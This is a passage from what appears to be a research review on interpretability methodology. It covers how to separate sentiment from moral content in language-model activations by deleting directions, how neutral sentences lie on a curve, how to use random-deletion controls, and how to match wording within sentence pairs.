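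In three models, the average difference between positive and negative texts pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98 on new events. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference within a typical pair, so deleting it left 83 to 91% of the length. The remainder contained more than noise, because Du and colleagues could use it to identify a text's tone or audience more accurately than chance.

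Some of that remainder may have little to do with sentiment, since the two versions also describe different outcomes in different words. Much of it should average out in a difference of means over many varied pairs, and deleting the shared direction may work fairly well there. The method is less suitable for a trained probe or the score of a single text, where the remainder can still affect the result. It is also risky if all the wrong acts are described in one register, because a sentiment direction from formal texts would miss whatever is specific to casual ones.

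Neutral texts cause a further problem. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sentence-embedding model, neutral sentences lie to one side of the straight line between negative and positive ones, so that all the sentences together form a curve. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports nonlinear structure in how language models represent emotion. If language models have a similar curve, deleting the line from negative to positive would leave part of the emotional difference between a wrong act and a neutral one, which is the contrast many moral datasets use.

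Deleting several directions at once removes more, but any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, regardless of what is removed. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues therefore compared deleting emotion directions with random deletions that changed the activations by the same amount. They tested eight emotions, including joy and anger, in two small Qwen models. On tweets, deleting the emotion directions lowered sentiment classification accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the random deletions did. On film reviews, the extra losses were only 0.7 and 0.6 points and were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

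Khan and colleagues often had to delete only part of the emotion component to keep the changes equal, so a full deletion might have had a larger effect. Tests of moral judgment need the same control. If deleting sentiment weakens a model's moral judgments, that is evidence of a link only if it weakens them more than an equally large random deletion does.

A writer can also combine these methods by matching the wording within each pair, which takes little effort and removes little of the moral content, and varying the pleasantness of the events across pairs. A regression can then adjust for the small gaps that remain. If the sentences are still strained, the writer can use natural wording and compare moral pairs with non-moral pairs of the same form, as Liga and colleagues did.
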